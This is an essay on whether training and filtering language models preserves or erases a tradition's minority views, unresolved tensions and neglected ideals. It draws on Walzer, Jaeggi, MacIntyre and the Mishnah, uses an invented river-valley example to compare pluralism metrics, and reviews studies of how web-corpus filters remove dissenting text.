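# Whether training on human text preserves or averages away a tradition's internal dissent

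## Why criticism from within needs a tradition's dissenting voices

A tradition, such as Rabbinic Judaism, Islamic law or academic philosophy, is a body of practice and thought that one generation passes to the next, including its members' arguments about it. Its internal dissent consists of views that only a few members hold, conflicts that nobody has settled, and ideals that members profess but don't act on. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn about traditions from large amounts of human writing. Developers then train them further to give answers that people prefer. Dissent could be lost during either kind of training, or it could already be missing from the writing.

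Losing a tradition's dissent would matter most to people who want to criticize the tradition as its members do. Reformers often judge a society's conduct by its own standards, which philosophers call immanent criticism. The majority's current opinion is often a poor source for those standards.

### Walzer's connected critic

The American political theorist Michael Walzer gave an influential account of such criticism in lectures at Harvard. *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (Walzer, 1985) compares three ways of doing moral philosophy. Discoverers claim to find a moral law independent of any society, through revelation or detached reasoning. Inventors design a morality by a procedure that everyone could accept, as John Rawls did in his theory of justice. Interpreters argue about what the morality they already share requires of them, and Walzer thinks most real moral argument is of this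 sort. People who ask what is right soon end up debating what a career is, which talents deserve recognition and whether equal opportunity is a right, and these questions arise only within a particular tradition of moral talk.

Walzer argues that interpreters can work only with existing moralities without having to defend existing arrangements, because those moralities contain more than a defence of them. Following Karl Marx and the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, he reasons that rulers have to justify themselves in terms their subjects can accept, and so commit themselves to standards they will not meet. The middle classes of the French Revolution, for example, used "equality" mainly to mean equality before the law and careers open to talent, but they also needed the word's larger meanings to win support from the classes below them. Later radicals used those larger meanings against capitalism.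 Gramsci describes critics as taking something "secondary and subordinate" in an old ideology and making it the core of a new one.

Criticism from within works only if the subordinate meaning is still available to critics. Walzer says the ruling ideology demoted the wider sense of equality but never eliminated it. If every speech and pamphlet had used the word only in its narrow sense, the radicals would have had to bring their standard from outside the tradition.

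Walzer calls someone who argues this way a connected critic. Such a critic is a member who appeals to principles that fellow members recognize, and whose critical distance, Walzer writes, "is measured in inches". He illustrates the advantage with two biblical prophets. Jonah goes to the foreign city of Nineveh and prophesies its destruction in a single sentence. He knows nothing of the city's religion or history, so he can appeal at most to a minimal code against violence that nearly all peoples share. Amos preaches to his own people in the eighth century BCE. He knows their laws and their memory of slavery in Egypt, so he can tell them in detail where they have gone wrong.

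Walzer also denies that anyone could find the best interpretation of a morality by adding up everybody's interpretations through "a complicated piece of survey research". He compares interpreting a morality to reading a poem, where the best reading may be a new one that explains a line everyone else had misunderstood. A perfect survey of a tradition's members would therefore establish which interpretation is most common, but not which is best.

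Walzer's theory does not always require minority opinion, however. Some of the critics he discusses use orthodox material. John Locke, arguing for religious toleration in the 1680s, relied on the standard Protestant belief that only sincere faith saves. He reasoned that force cannot produce sincerity, so persecution cannot achieve its stated aim. The novelist Ignazio Silone, whom Walzer quotes, described becoming a revolutionary simply by taking seriously what his teachers had taught him. Walzer also concedes that communities differ in how much material they offer a critic. In a small and beleaguered one, such as the Amish, a critic may have to appeal to the wider Protestant tradition or to American liberalism.

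### When the standards themselves conflict

In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2018), the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi distinguishes internal criticism from immanent criticism. An internal critic points to a norm people already accept, shows that their practice falls short of it and asks them to bring the two back into line. Jaeggi thinks this is too modest a task, and she uses "immanent criticism" for cases where the critic shows that there are problems with the norms as well as the practice.

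Marx's analysis of wage labour is the classic case. Employer and worker enter a contract as free and equal parties, and the law upholds their freedom and equality. But a worker who owns nothing has to accept some employer's terms, so the system of free contracts produces dependence. Stricter respect for freedom of contract would not fix this, because freedom of contract helps produce the dependence. Jaeggi's critic therefore tests the norm and the practice against each other and expects both to change. People would have to reorganize work and revise what they mean by freedom.

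Krüger, in *Symposium zu Rahel Jaeggi*, explains why Jaeggi finds internal criticism too weak. In a plural society, it is hard to say who is inside a community and who is outside it. Internal criticism also tends toward relativism, because it takes the community's framework as given and cannot move beyond it. Jaeggi wants standards that come from the context but can still take people beyond it.

Philosophers disagree about whether this objection applies to Walzer. Jaeggi treats his critic as a model of internal criticism, but *What is Immanent Critique?* places Walzer with Charles Taylor and Axel Honneth, among theorists who in effect practise immanent critique because they look for unrealized potential in existing practices. Walzer's examples support both readings. Amos mostly demands that people obey a law they already have, while the radicals who reinterpreted equality changed what the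 norm meant. Both count as "immanent criticism" in the broad sense of criticism by standards found within a society or tradition.

To hold people to an accepted norm, a critic needs the norm and some evidence that they broke it. But to show that two norms conflict, a critic needs a source that states both without softening either and leaves the conflict visible. An account that has already reconciled the norms, however fair it sounds, removes the conflict the critic would point to.

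People learn what their norms mean partly from those with the power to interpret them, so an oppressive arrangement can distort the standard by which its members judge it. If the prevailing reading of "a good wife" or "a loyal servant" already includes subordination, a critic who judges conduct by that reading will find nothing wrong with the subordination. One response is for the critic to deliberately side with how the people harmed by the arrangement understand themselves, which requires a record of that understanding.

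### MacIntyre on tradition as argument

Walzer and Jaeggi explain what a critic does with a tradition, while Alasdair MacIntyre, a Scottish-born moral philosopher, explains what a tradition is. In *After Virtue* (1981), he defines a living tradition as a "historically extended, socially embodied argument", and its members argue partly about what the tradition is for. Members of a university that carries on a tradition of learning will keep arguing about what a university ought to be, just as doctors who carry on a tradition of medicine will keep arguing about what good medicine is.

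In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre adds that a tradition's members define and redefine its fundamental agreements through conflict, both with outsiders who reject the agreements and with fellow members who accept them but dispute their meaning. A tradition enters what he calls an epistemological crisis when it reaches problems that its own methods cannot solve. A successful resolution has to solve the problems, explain why the tradition had been stuck, and keep enough continuity with earlier beliefs for members to recognize the result as theirs. Checking whether a proposed solution does these things requires knowing what the members had been unable to resolve.

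If MacIntyre is right, a summary that gives a tradition's conclusions but leaves out its disputes misrepresents what kind of thing a tradition is, even if every sentence in it is true. On his account, a list of every opinion ever voiced would also misdescribe the tradition if it didn't show what members agreed on or which views prevailed.

Walzer tells a story from the Talmud that fits this view. Rabbi Eliezer, alone against his colleagues in a dispute over the law, calls for miracles to prove him right. A tree flies through the air, a stream runs backwards, and a voice from heaven declares that the law is as he says. Rabbi Joshua answers that the law "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. For Walzer, the story shows that there is a body of moral knowledge and sages who argue about it, and nothing further that could end the argument. He also quotes a commentary on Psalms in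 which God gives Moses forty-nine arguments for declaring a thing clean and forty-nine for declaring it unclean, and tells him to follow the majority. A record of the ruling alone would omit all ninety-eight arguments, including the forty-nine that support it.

A tradition can look unanimous in retrospect because one side of an old argument won. A common objection to such examples is that ancient Israel had an unusually coherent morality, while modern societies have only competing ones. Walzer answers that the coherence came later and was largely the work of the prophets, who picked and chose from contentious and plural material.

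### Three kinds of dissenting material

A minority strand is a position that few members of a tradition hold, or that its authorities have rejected. Rabbis discussed such positions in the Mishnah, the collection of Jewish law that they compiled around 200 CE. In the tractate Eduyot ("Testimonies") 1:5–6, they ask why the opinion of a single sage who disagrees with many is recorded at all, since the law follows the majority.

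The anonymous answer in paragraph 5 is that a later court may come to approve the individual's opinion and rely on it. The paragraph then adds that a court cannot annul another court's decision unless it is greater in wisdom and in number. Commentators disagree about how this rule bears on the answer. One reading is that a recorded minority opinion gives even a lesser court a basis for overturning the earlier decision, while another is that the later court must still be the greater one. On both readings, the record keeps open a way for the law to change.

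Rabbi Judah gives a nearly opposite answer in paragraph 6. In his view, the sages record a rejected opinion so that people can identify it and set it aside. If someone reports having received a teaching that contradicts the settled law, others can use the record to reply that he heard the opinion of such-and-such a sage, which the majority overruled.

The two answers differ about the purpose of the record but agree almost entirely about its contents. A later court that wants to rely on the opinion needs to know what it was, and has nothing to reconsider if the record omits it. Someone who wants to dismiss the opinion also needs to know what it was, along with who held it and that it lost. Without those last two details, the rejected view may circulate as if it were law, which is what worried Judah. Keeping a minority view therefore does not commit anyone to endorsing it or to giving it the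 same standing as the ruling.

An unresolved tension is a conflict between two of a tradition's commitments that its members have not reconciled. Israelite religion required people to offer sacrifices, observe festivals and treat the poor justly. Amos set justice against ritual, declaring that God despised the people's feasts and wanted justice to flow like water. Walzer points out that Amos and his opponent Amaziah, a priest at the shrine of Beth-El, could each have cited texts and found supporters in the crowd. He thinks Amos gave the more convincing account of the religion, and notes that Amaziah offered no positive case in reply. Even so, the dispute remained unsettled, partly because "worship is easier than justice".

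Such a tension need not divide a community into a majority and a minority. One person can sincerely hold both commitments and feel the conflict between them, so an opinion poll could show near-unanimous support for both without revealing it.

A **neglected ideal** is a standard that a tradition professes but does not act on. The law in Exodus 22 requires a lender who takes a neighbour's cloak as security to return it by sunset, since the neighbour has nothing else to sleep in. Amos accuses the rich of lying down beside their altars on clothes taken as security. As Walzer observes, the complaint makes no sense without the law, and Amos could count on his listeners to know it.

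Sometimes the ideal was never practised. The Social Revolutionaries, a radical Russian party, criticized rural capitalism by appealing to the communal life of the traditional village. Walzer suspects that their story about the village was largely fanciful, but many Russians recognized the values in it, and that was enough to make the criticism intelligible to them.

Neglected ideals and minority strands overlap in practice. The laws protecting the poor were professed standards, yet on Walzer's account priests like Amaziah treated them as secondary. The two differ in how easily a reader can find them. Members repeat their ideals often, in public and in writing, whereas a position that lost a vote may survive in one sentence of one book. The charge that people are failing their ideals, however, can be as rare as any minority opinion.

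### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Before training, the parameters are essentially random, and so are the predictions.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text that typically includes web pages, books and computer code. At each position the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T, the quantity that training reduces is

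−Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token x_t after seeing everything before it. A token that the model had given a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the total (using natural logarithms). A token it had given one chance in a hundred adds about 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to truth, or to whether a passage states a ruling or a dissent. The writing in the collection, and how often each thing occurs in it, determine what the model learns.

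Pretraining produces a base model, which continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with another question, as a page of exam problems would. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is all the training after pretraining. They usually begin by fine-tuning the model on example answers. Then comes preference tuning, in which people, or other models standing in for them, compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one.

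In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgments to train a reward model that predicts which answers the judges will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that answers with high scores become more probable. To keep it from drifting too far, they subtract a KL penalty, which grows with the distance between the new model's probabilities and those of the model they started from. A smaller penalty weight, β, allows stronger tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the comparisons without a separate reward model. In both methods, judges compare answers one request at a time and need not consider whether a thousand such answers would together reflect the range of views in a tradition.

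Software samples a model's answer one token at a time, drawing each at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same request can yield different answers. Suppose a model defends the majority position on some question with probability 0.9 and a minority position with probability 0.1. Someone who asks ten separate times has about a 65 percent chance of seeing the minority position at least once. If tuning lowers the minority position's probability to 0.01, that chance falls to about 10 percent. The model may still be able to explain the minority position well to a user who asks for it by name, but a user who has never heard of it will not know to ask.

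A minority strand, an unresolved tension and a neglected ideal could each disappear at a different point on this route. An overruled opinion may never have been written down, may occur too rarely for the model to learn much about it in pretraining, or may become improbable after raters favour its rivals in preference tuning. The model may learn two conflicting commitments but smooth over the conflict in its answers. An ideal that everyone professes will appear throughout the training text, but perhaps without the accusation that nobody lives up to it. Whether a model could still criticize a tradition from within after such losses depends on what is missing and whether a user can recover it. The question is therefore which of the three kinds of material survives each stage, from the written record through pretraining and preference tuning to ordinary use.

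## Mixing, averaging and collapsing: what it would mean to preserve dissent

A view can survive training in one sense and disappear in another. A small, invented numerical example helps to distinguish these senses.

Imagine a tradition shared by farming villages along a river. The upstream villages stand on land that their ancestors took from downstream families. A founding covenant, which everyone recites, lets them stay on condition that the downstream fields never go dry. Members disagree about how much of the river an upstream village may keep in a severe drought. Seventy percent say all of it, since a village must feed itself first. Twenty-five percent say half. The other 5 percent say none until the downstream fields have water, because the covenant makes this the condition of holding the land.

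### Four models of one disagreement

Suppose developers build four models of this tradition, and users ask each one how much water an upstream village may keep.

The proportional model gives one view per answer, chosen at random with probabilities of 70, 25 and 5 percent. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this distributional pluralism: the model is as likely to give a response as the population it represents. A critic can find every view, but only by asking often enough. The chance that ten independent answers all omit the 5 percent view is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, and a user would need 59 answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If preference tuning, which tends to concentrate answers on those that judges favour, cut the view's probability to 0.1 percent, the user would need about 3,000 answers for the same chance.

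The compromise model averages the three views. If they allow an upstream village 100, 50 and 0 percent of the river, their weighted mean is 0.70 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 = 82.5 percent. The model always answers that a village may keep most of the water but should release a fair amount, which no member believes. The critic loses both the dissent and the majority view, and so has no real position to argue against.

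The majority model always answers that the village may keep everything, which is the extreme case of mode collapse. Its users at least learn what most members think, and a critic could still hold those members to their own reasoning, for instance by showing that a village kept far more than it needed to feed itself. But users can't tell from the answers that anyone disputes the rule.

The list model states all three views in every answer. Sorensen and colleagues call this Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, a term from political science for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. They count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They define the Overton window for a question as the set of all its reasonable answers, and a response is Overton-pluralistic if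 it contains the whole set.

This seems to be the best of the four models for a critic, but it depends on who decides which views the window includes. One method Sorensen and colleagues suggest is polling people and setting a minimum level of support. A minimum of 10 percent would remove the downstream view from every answer, whereas the proportional model would still give it one time in twenty. Such a filter is especially likely to remove views that a tradition's authorities reject.

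A list can also mislead readers about the standing of each view. Three views in paragraphs of equal length look equally well supported, and Sorensen and colleagues warn of this false balance. They suggest stating how much support each view has, which is close to what Rabbi Judah wanted from the Mishnah's record of overruled opinions. Dividing a view into several entries can also distort the list. If a developer splits the majority view into two variants, it fills half of a four-item list without gaining supporters. Longer lists have other drawbacks. As *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) points out, adding one group's view may lower another group's approval of the answer, and long answers are harder to read.

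People could easily mistake the compromise model for the list model because both sound balanced, but an answer that falls between the positions in a dispute may contain none of them. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which coverage of viewpoints had a moderately negative correlation with political neutrality.

### Five senses of "preserved"

When people say that a model preserves a tradition's dissent, they may mean that the training text records the dissent, or that the model learns it, expresses it by default, can produce it on request, or uses it without being asked.

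Suppose the training collection includes a downstream preacher's sermon on the covenant that expresses the 5 percent view. If the sermon appears only once among thousands of pages defending the majority's reading, the model may not learn its argument. The model might then complete "the covenant requires upstream villages to" with the majority's reading, whatever text comes before those words.

A model that has learned the argument may still not produce it by default. It might complete the sermon correctly when given its opening lines, yet defend the majority view in 999 of 1,000 answers to a plain question about droughts.

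A model that voices a view may not be able to explain it on request. The list model might include the line "a few members put downstream fields first" but, when a user asks for a full defence, produce a plea for kindness that never mentions the covenant. Sorensen and colleagues use the term steerable pluralism for a model's ability to take up a given perspective faithfully. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that evaluators have to check that the answer moved toward what holders of the view actually think, not just away from the default.

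The opposite also happens, as *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found with a newspaper debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. When models from five companies received only the question, their representative answers all made the same hedged case for basic hygiene without pursuing sterility. When the researchers asked for a varied set of essays, four of the five also argued, as one human writer had, that nineteenth-century social conditions and later advertising had created the obsession.

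A model may be able to explain a view on request but still leave it out when it matters, whereas Amos raised the law on cloaks without being asked. Suppose a user asks for comments on an upstream village's drought plan, which lets the village keep the whole river. A model that could explain the downstream view perfectly might praise the plan's clear schedule and suggest better pumps without mentioning the covenant.

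### Variety of wording and variety of position

Many studies report that training raises or lowers a model's "diversity" without measuring positions. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowd workers to write sets of replies to the same prompt. When the prompt asked what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes, one set of replies ranged from "pretty much everything" to "nothing, really" to asking why the person cared. Another set gave five differently worded versions of "not much". Human raters could distinguish sets with varied content from sets that varied only in wording, but measures that count distinct word sequences could not. Tevet and Berant also found that raising the sampling temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, mostly changed the text's form, not its meaning.

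Word-based measures can rate the less diverse of two sets of sentences as more diverse. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, compared two sets of sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One included a couple who left the dog behind, while the other mostly rearranged a single scene. A measure of word overlap rated the rearrangements as more diverse (0.593 against 0.486), but a measure that compared meanings ranked the two sets correctly. Some word-based measures also gave high scores to nonsense. By such measures, the majority model could look diverse just by rephrasing one ruling in many ways.

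Variety in wording and variety in meaning sometimes move in opposite directions. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) describes a study in which instruction-tuned models used more varied words than their base models but expressed less varied meanings. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024), human-written summaries varied little in vocabulary and grammar but varied more in meaning than human writing for the paper's other tasks.

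One remedy is to extract the positions before comparing them. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, used a language model to reduce each response to single statements that someone could agree or disagree with, dropping facts, hedges and pleasantries. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) uses a cruder method, labeling each answer as yes, no, both or other. Asked whether an upstream village may keep the whole river, the 25 percent and the 5 percent would both answer no, so these labels would merge two groups that disagree over half the water.

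### What measures of position detect and miss

After sorting answers by position, evaluators can calculate how widely they spread. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when every answer takes the same position and grows as the answers divide more evenly. For shares of 70, 25 and 5 percent, it is about 0.75, using natural logarithms. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the fraction of the positions people hold that a model also produces. The four models score as follows over many answers.

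| Model | Entropy across answers | Positions covered | Answers that include the 5% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0.75 | 3 of 3 | 1 in 20 |
| Compromise | 0 | 0 of 3 | None |
| Majority | 0 | 1 of 3 | None |
| List | 0 | 3 of 3 | All |

Entropy is zero for three of the models, including one that states every view in every answer, because entropy here measures variation between answers, not within them.

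*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a related measure, the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers coincide. For the villagers it is 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.05² = 0.555. Its inverse, 1.80, is the effective number of choices. The paper divides the model's collision probability by the population's. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates that the model varies more than people do. The majority model has a collision probability of 1, so its ratio is 1/0.555, or 1.80. But suppose a model gives the majority view two-thirds of the time and the half-share view one-third of the time, and never gives the downstream view. Its collision probability is 0.556 and its ratio is almost exactly 1, so it would pass as well calibrated.

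Variance has a similar limitation. The villagers' views on what percentage of the river a village may keep have a variance of about 819. A model that answered "all of it" 91 percent of the time and "none of it" 9 percent of the time would match that figure without ever giving the 25 percent view. Variance also requires a numerical scale, which most disputes within a tradition don't have.

Evaluators can instead compare the shares directly. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the population's. Shares of 70, 30 and 0 percent and shares of 65, 30 and 5 percent are both at a distance of 0.05 from the villagers' shares, but only the first set omits an answer that some villagers give. Wu and Bodhwani give a comparable example and recommend reporting missing minority answers separately from the overall fit.

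None of the measures that look only at spread can detect an invented view. If a model replaced the downstream view with a proposal to auction the water, which no villager supports, and gave it 5 percent of the time, its entropy and collision probability would not change. The share of unique arguments has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues count an argument as unique if no other argument in its group substantially overlaps with it. To compare groups of different sizes, they calculate the expected share of unique arguments in a random sample of m:

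U_m(G) = (1/|G|) Σ C(|G| − 1 − d_i, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1),

where |G| is the size of the group, d_i is the number of others that match argument i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In a group of ten, an argument with one match has a 56 percent chance of looking unique in a sample of five. The formula contains no term for what people actually argue. When Kim and colleagues asked Google's Gemini for varied essays, 82 percent of its main arguments were unique, more than the human writers' 65.3 percent, yet it covered only 55 percent of the human arguments.

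Coverage therefore has to be read alongside a second measure, which Wu and Bodhwani call validity, the fraction of the model's positions that people hold. If a model offered the majority view, the half-share view and four views that nobody holds, its coverage would be two-thirds and its validity one-third. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) applies a similar pair of measures to open-ended writing. In one task, people and five fairly small open models suggested unusual uses for everyday objects. At a temperature of 0.3, the models came close to 21 percent of the human ideas, and 97 percent of the models' ideas fell within the human range. At a temperature of 1.0, those figures were 50 and 92 percent. A second group of people came close to 89 percent of the human ideas. Across the study's tasks, models fell furthest behind people on the responses that were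 least like the rest.

Coverage does not identify which views are missing, even when it is reported alongside validity. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) finds this gap in existing studies of Overton pluralism. A model that covers two of three views gets the same score whether the omitted view is held by a quarter of the villagers or a twentieth.

### Right proportions, wrong reasons

Suppose a model gives the downstream view in exactly 5 percent of its answers, but explains each time that upstream villagers ought to be generous. It would score perfectly on entropy, distance from the population and coverage of rulings. But the minority's reason was that upstream villages hold their land on a condition they are now breaking. A critic who relied on this model would ask the villages for a favour, when members of the tradition could accuse them of violating a covenant they recite every spring. Evaluators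 need to compare reasons as well as answers because, as Wu and Bodhwani observe, matching how often people give each answer does not show that a model has recovered their reasons.

A model can also attach views to the wrong people. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one choosing an option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and a model that swaps the two figures. The average is 50 percent either way, so the model matches the overall result perfectly but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points. If the river model attributed the downstream view to upstream farmers, readers would mistake a grievance of dispossessed families for self-denial by their neighbours.

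Finally, the same pooled totals can describe different kinds of disagreement. The villagers might form three steady factions, or each of them might waver, giving the majority answer on most days and the downstream answer on a few. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) uses a measure that could help tell these cases apart, because it relates the variation within each simulated individual to the variation across the simulated population. The difference matters to a critic, who must give steady opponents a reason to change sides but can appeal to the force of the covenant that wavering villagers already feel.

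## Which dissent reaches the training text

In the invented river valley, a model could learn the downstream preacher's sermon only if someone wrote it down, someone else kept a copy, and a developer collected that copy and did not discard it. Small losses at these four steps multiply. The downstream view starts at odds of 5 to 95. If pages defending it are 70 percent as likely as other pages to get through each step, those odds are multiplied by 0.7⁴, or about 0.24, and the view ends up with about 1.2 percent of the text.

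### Dissent that nobody wrote down

People who depend on the powerful have good reason to keep their criticism out of writing. In *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), the political scientist James C. Scott calls what they say among themselves the hidden transcript. He contrasts it with the public transcript, the way rulers and subordinates talk and act in front of each other. One of his examples is Aggy, an enslaved cook in the American South, who said nothing while her master beat her daughter. After he left, she told Mary Livermore, a governess from New England, that a day was coming when such blows would fall on white people. Her words survive because Livermore later published them.

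Scott also describes two versions of Christianity among enslaved people. Preachers approved by the masters taught meekness and obedience. In secret meetings, enslaved people dwelt instead on Moses and the escape from Egypt, which Amos had invoked against the rich of his day. White clergy printed their sermons and catechisms. The version from the secret meetings reached paper mainly through songs, the memoirs of people who had escaped, and interviews conducted decades later.

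Some hidden criticism enters public life disguised as folktales, jokes and rumours. A training collection may well contain the tale of a weak animal that outwits a strong one, but not the conversation in which listeners applied it to their master. The written record can therefore make people look more content than they were, and building the corpus more carefully cannot correct this.

### Views that survive in their opponents' books

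The Carvakas, materialists of ancient and medieval India, held that consciousness ends with the body. They rejected karma, the afterlife and the authority of the Vedas, Hinduism's oldest scriptures. No copy of their founding text survives, so scholars reconstruct it from fragments that Hindu, Buddhist and Jain writers quoted to refute the Carvakas. The best-known summary of their views comes from Madhava, a fourteenth-century follower of the rival Vedanta school.

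Madhava's chapter includes a verse that advises people to live happily and eat ghee (clarified butter) even if they have to borrow for it. Ramkrishna Bhattacharya, a historian of the school, argued that the older wording told people to live happily because nothing escapes death. Most people know the ghee version, which turns a remark about mortality into advice to live beyond one's means.

Historians of early Christianity had a similar problem with the Gnostics, who broadly taught that a lesser god had made the material world and that secret knowledge could free people from it. For centuries, scholars relied mostly on bishops such as Irenaeus of Lyon, who wrote against the Gnostics around 180 CE. In 1945, villagers near Nag Hammadi in Egypt found a jar of Coptic books containing about fifty texts, many of them Gnostic. These texts differ so much that some historians now doubt whether "Gnosticism"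 was ever a single movement.

An opponent's book helps readers dismiss a view, as Rabbi Judah wanted. But it is a poor source for a later court that wants to adopt the view, because opponents have little reason to present its best arguments. A model that learned the view from such books would also have learned it from text that almost always includes a refutation.

### What a culture reprints, and what archives keep

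Later generations read only part of the writing that survives. In *The Long Revolution* (1961), the Welsh critic Raymond Williams distinguished three levels of culture. The lived culture of a period is fully available only to the people alive in it. The recorded culture is everything they leave behind. The selective tradition is the small part of the record that later generations reprint, teach and cite. Williams remarked that even specialists have not read every nineteenth-century novel. Each generation selects according to its own interests, so a later one can return to the record and choose differently.

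This selection affects how much text related to each work a training collection contains. A novel taught in schools generates new editions, study guides, reviews and student essays, while a forgotten pamphlet from the same year may have been scanned once or not at all.

Digitization partly reverses the selection, because libraries often scan whole shelves, including books nobody has borrowed for a century. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) describes the release of 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard Library, about 242 billion tokens. A scholar who read a book every day for sixty years would finish about 22,000, just over 2 percent of them. A model trained on the whole collection would have processed dissenting books that no living specialist has opened, so it could cover more of the dissent that was printed and then forgotten than any syllabus does.

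However, archives cannot supply what nobody printed, and public-domain books are mostly old. Developers also use these books only as a secondary source. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) points out that state-of-the-art models rely overwhelmingly on web text.

### From web pages to a corpus

Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, which Google researchers had made from the archive's April 2019 snapshot. The snapshot's English pages held 1.4 trillion tokens, of which C4 kept 156 billion. In a sample of C4's pages, 51.3 percent came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4 percent as many pages as the United States and Nigeria 0.03 percent as many, although both have tens of millions of English speakers. Server location is only a rough guide to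 a page's origin, since a Nigerian church may rent space in an American data centre. Even so, disputes among Nigerian Christians were probably underrepresented before any filtering by content.

Language-detection software removes more text. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose creators describe themselves on an "about" page, then ran ten common filters on them. One language detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a first test for English. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others contained names that the software did not recognize as English. The software could also remove an English commentary that quotes long passages of Hebrew or Arabic, because it mixes languages.

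Deduplication, which deletes repeated copies, can help a minority. If a hundred websites carry the majority's favourite sermon and five carry a dissenting preacher's, one copy of each remains. But software that looks for near-identical text won't merge a thousand differently worded defences of the majority view. Deduplication also deletes the minority's own repeated copies, and repetition affects how well a model learns a text.

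C4's developers also deleted every page that contained any word from a list of mostly sexual terms. This removed about 8 percent of the pages (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21 percent of the text (from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens). The deleted pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the remaining pages. A long text has more chances to include a listed word, so the rule is more likely to delete the essays and sermons in which people argue at length. Dodge and colleagues found that the rule disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people.

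### Whose writing the filters remove

Developers use harm filters to remove offensive text and quality filters to remove text they consider poor. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on web pages from August 2024. They counted how many mentions of named people each filter would delete. Their term "post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. Five of the filters would delete the following percentages of mentions.

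| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| List of slurs | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Likeness to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 11.2 |
| Likeness to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6 | 33.1 | 42.6 | 33.4 |

The two quality filters, in the bottom rows, removed far more text than the harm filters but were poor at catching harm. The Reddit-based filter let through 69.3 percent of the sentences that harm filters had flagged. The slur list, one of the harm filters, matched the word "slave" more often than any other entry. A developer who used it would delete sentences from many accounts of slavery and from the laws on slaves in Exodus.

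*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines sentences that at least one of four harm filters had flagged. Of these, C4's word list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. The list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. Two students who reviewed 500 sentences would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged, often because they expressed a political viewpoint or gave practical information. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the filters may do better on ordinary text.

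Quality filters often favor certain subjects. When Lucy and colleagues kept only the top-scoring tenth of pages, a filter based on Reddit links retained 32 percent of pages from news and media sites, and one based on Wikipedia retained 26 percent of pages about research and universities. Pages whose authors had less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) found that a copy of OpenAI's GPT-3 filter gave higher scores to high school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that such filters often systematically exclude communities and topics.

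Other results are less discouraging for dissenters. Lucy and colleagues found that one widely used set of filtering rules removed 28.3 percent of organizations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals', although they had expected the filters to favour organizations, which can pay editors. Some filters also kept pages about God and church at a higher rate than average.

Newer filters rely on language models. Wettig and colleagues describe one that rates a page's educational value and another that selects text resembling a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations. In their experiments, the educational filter raised a small model's average score on nine tests from 51.6 to 54.2 percent. The tests cover knowledge and common sense, and each question has a correct answer, so a filter that removed a tradition's minority views would probably not lower the score.

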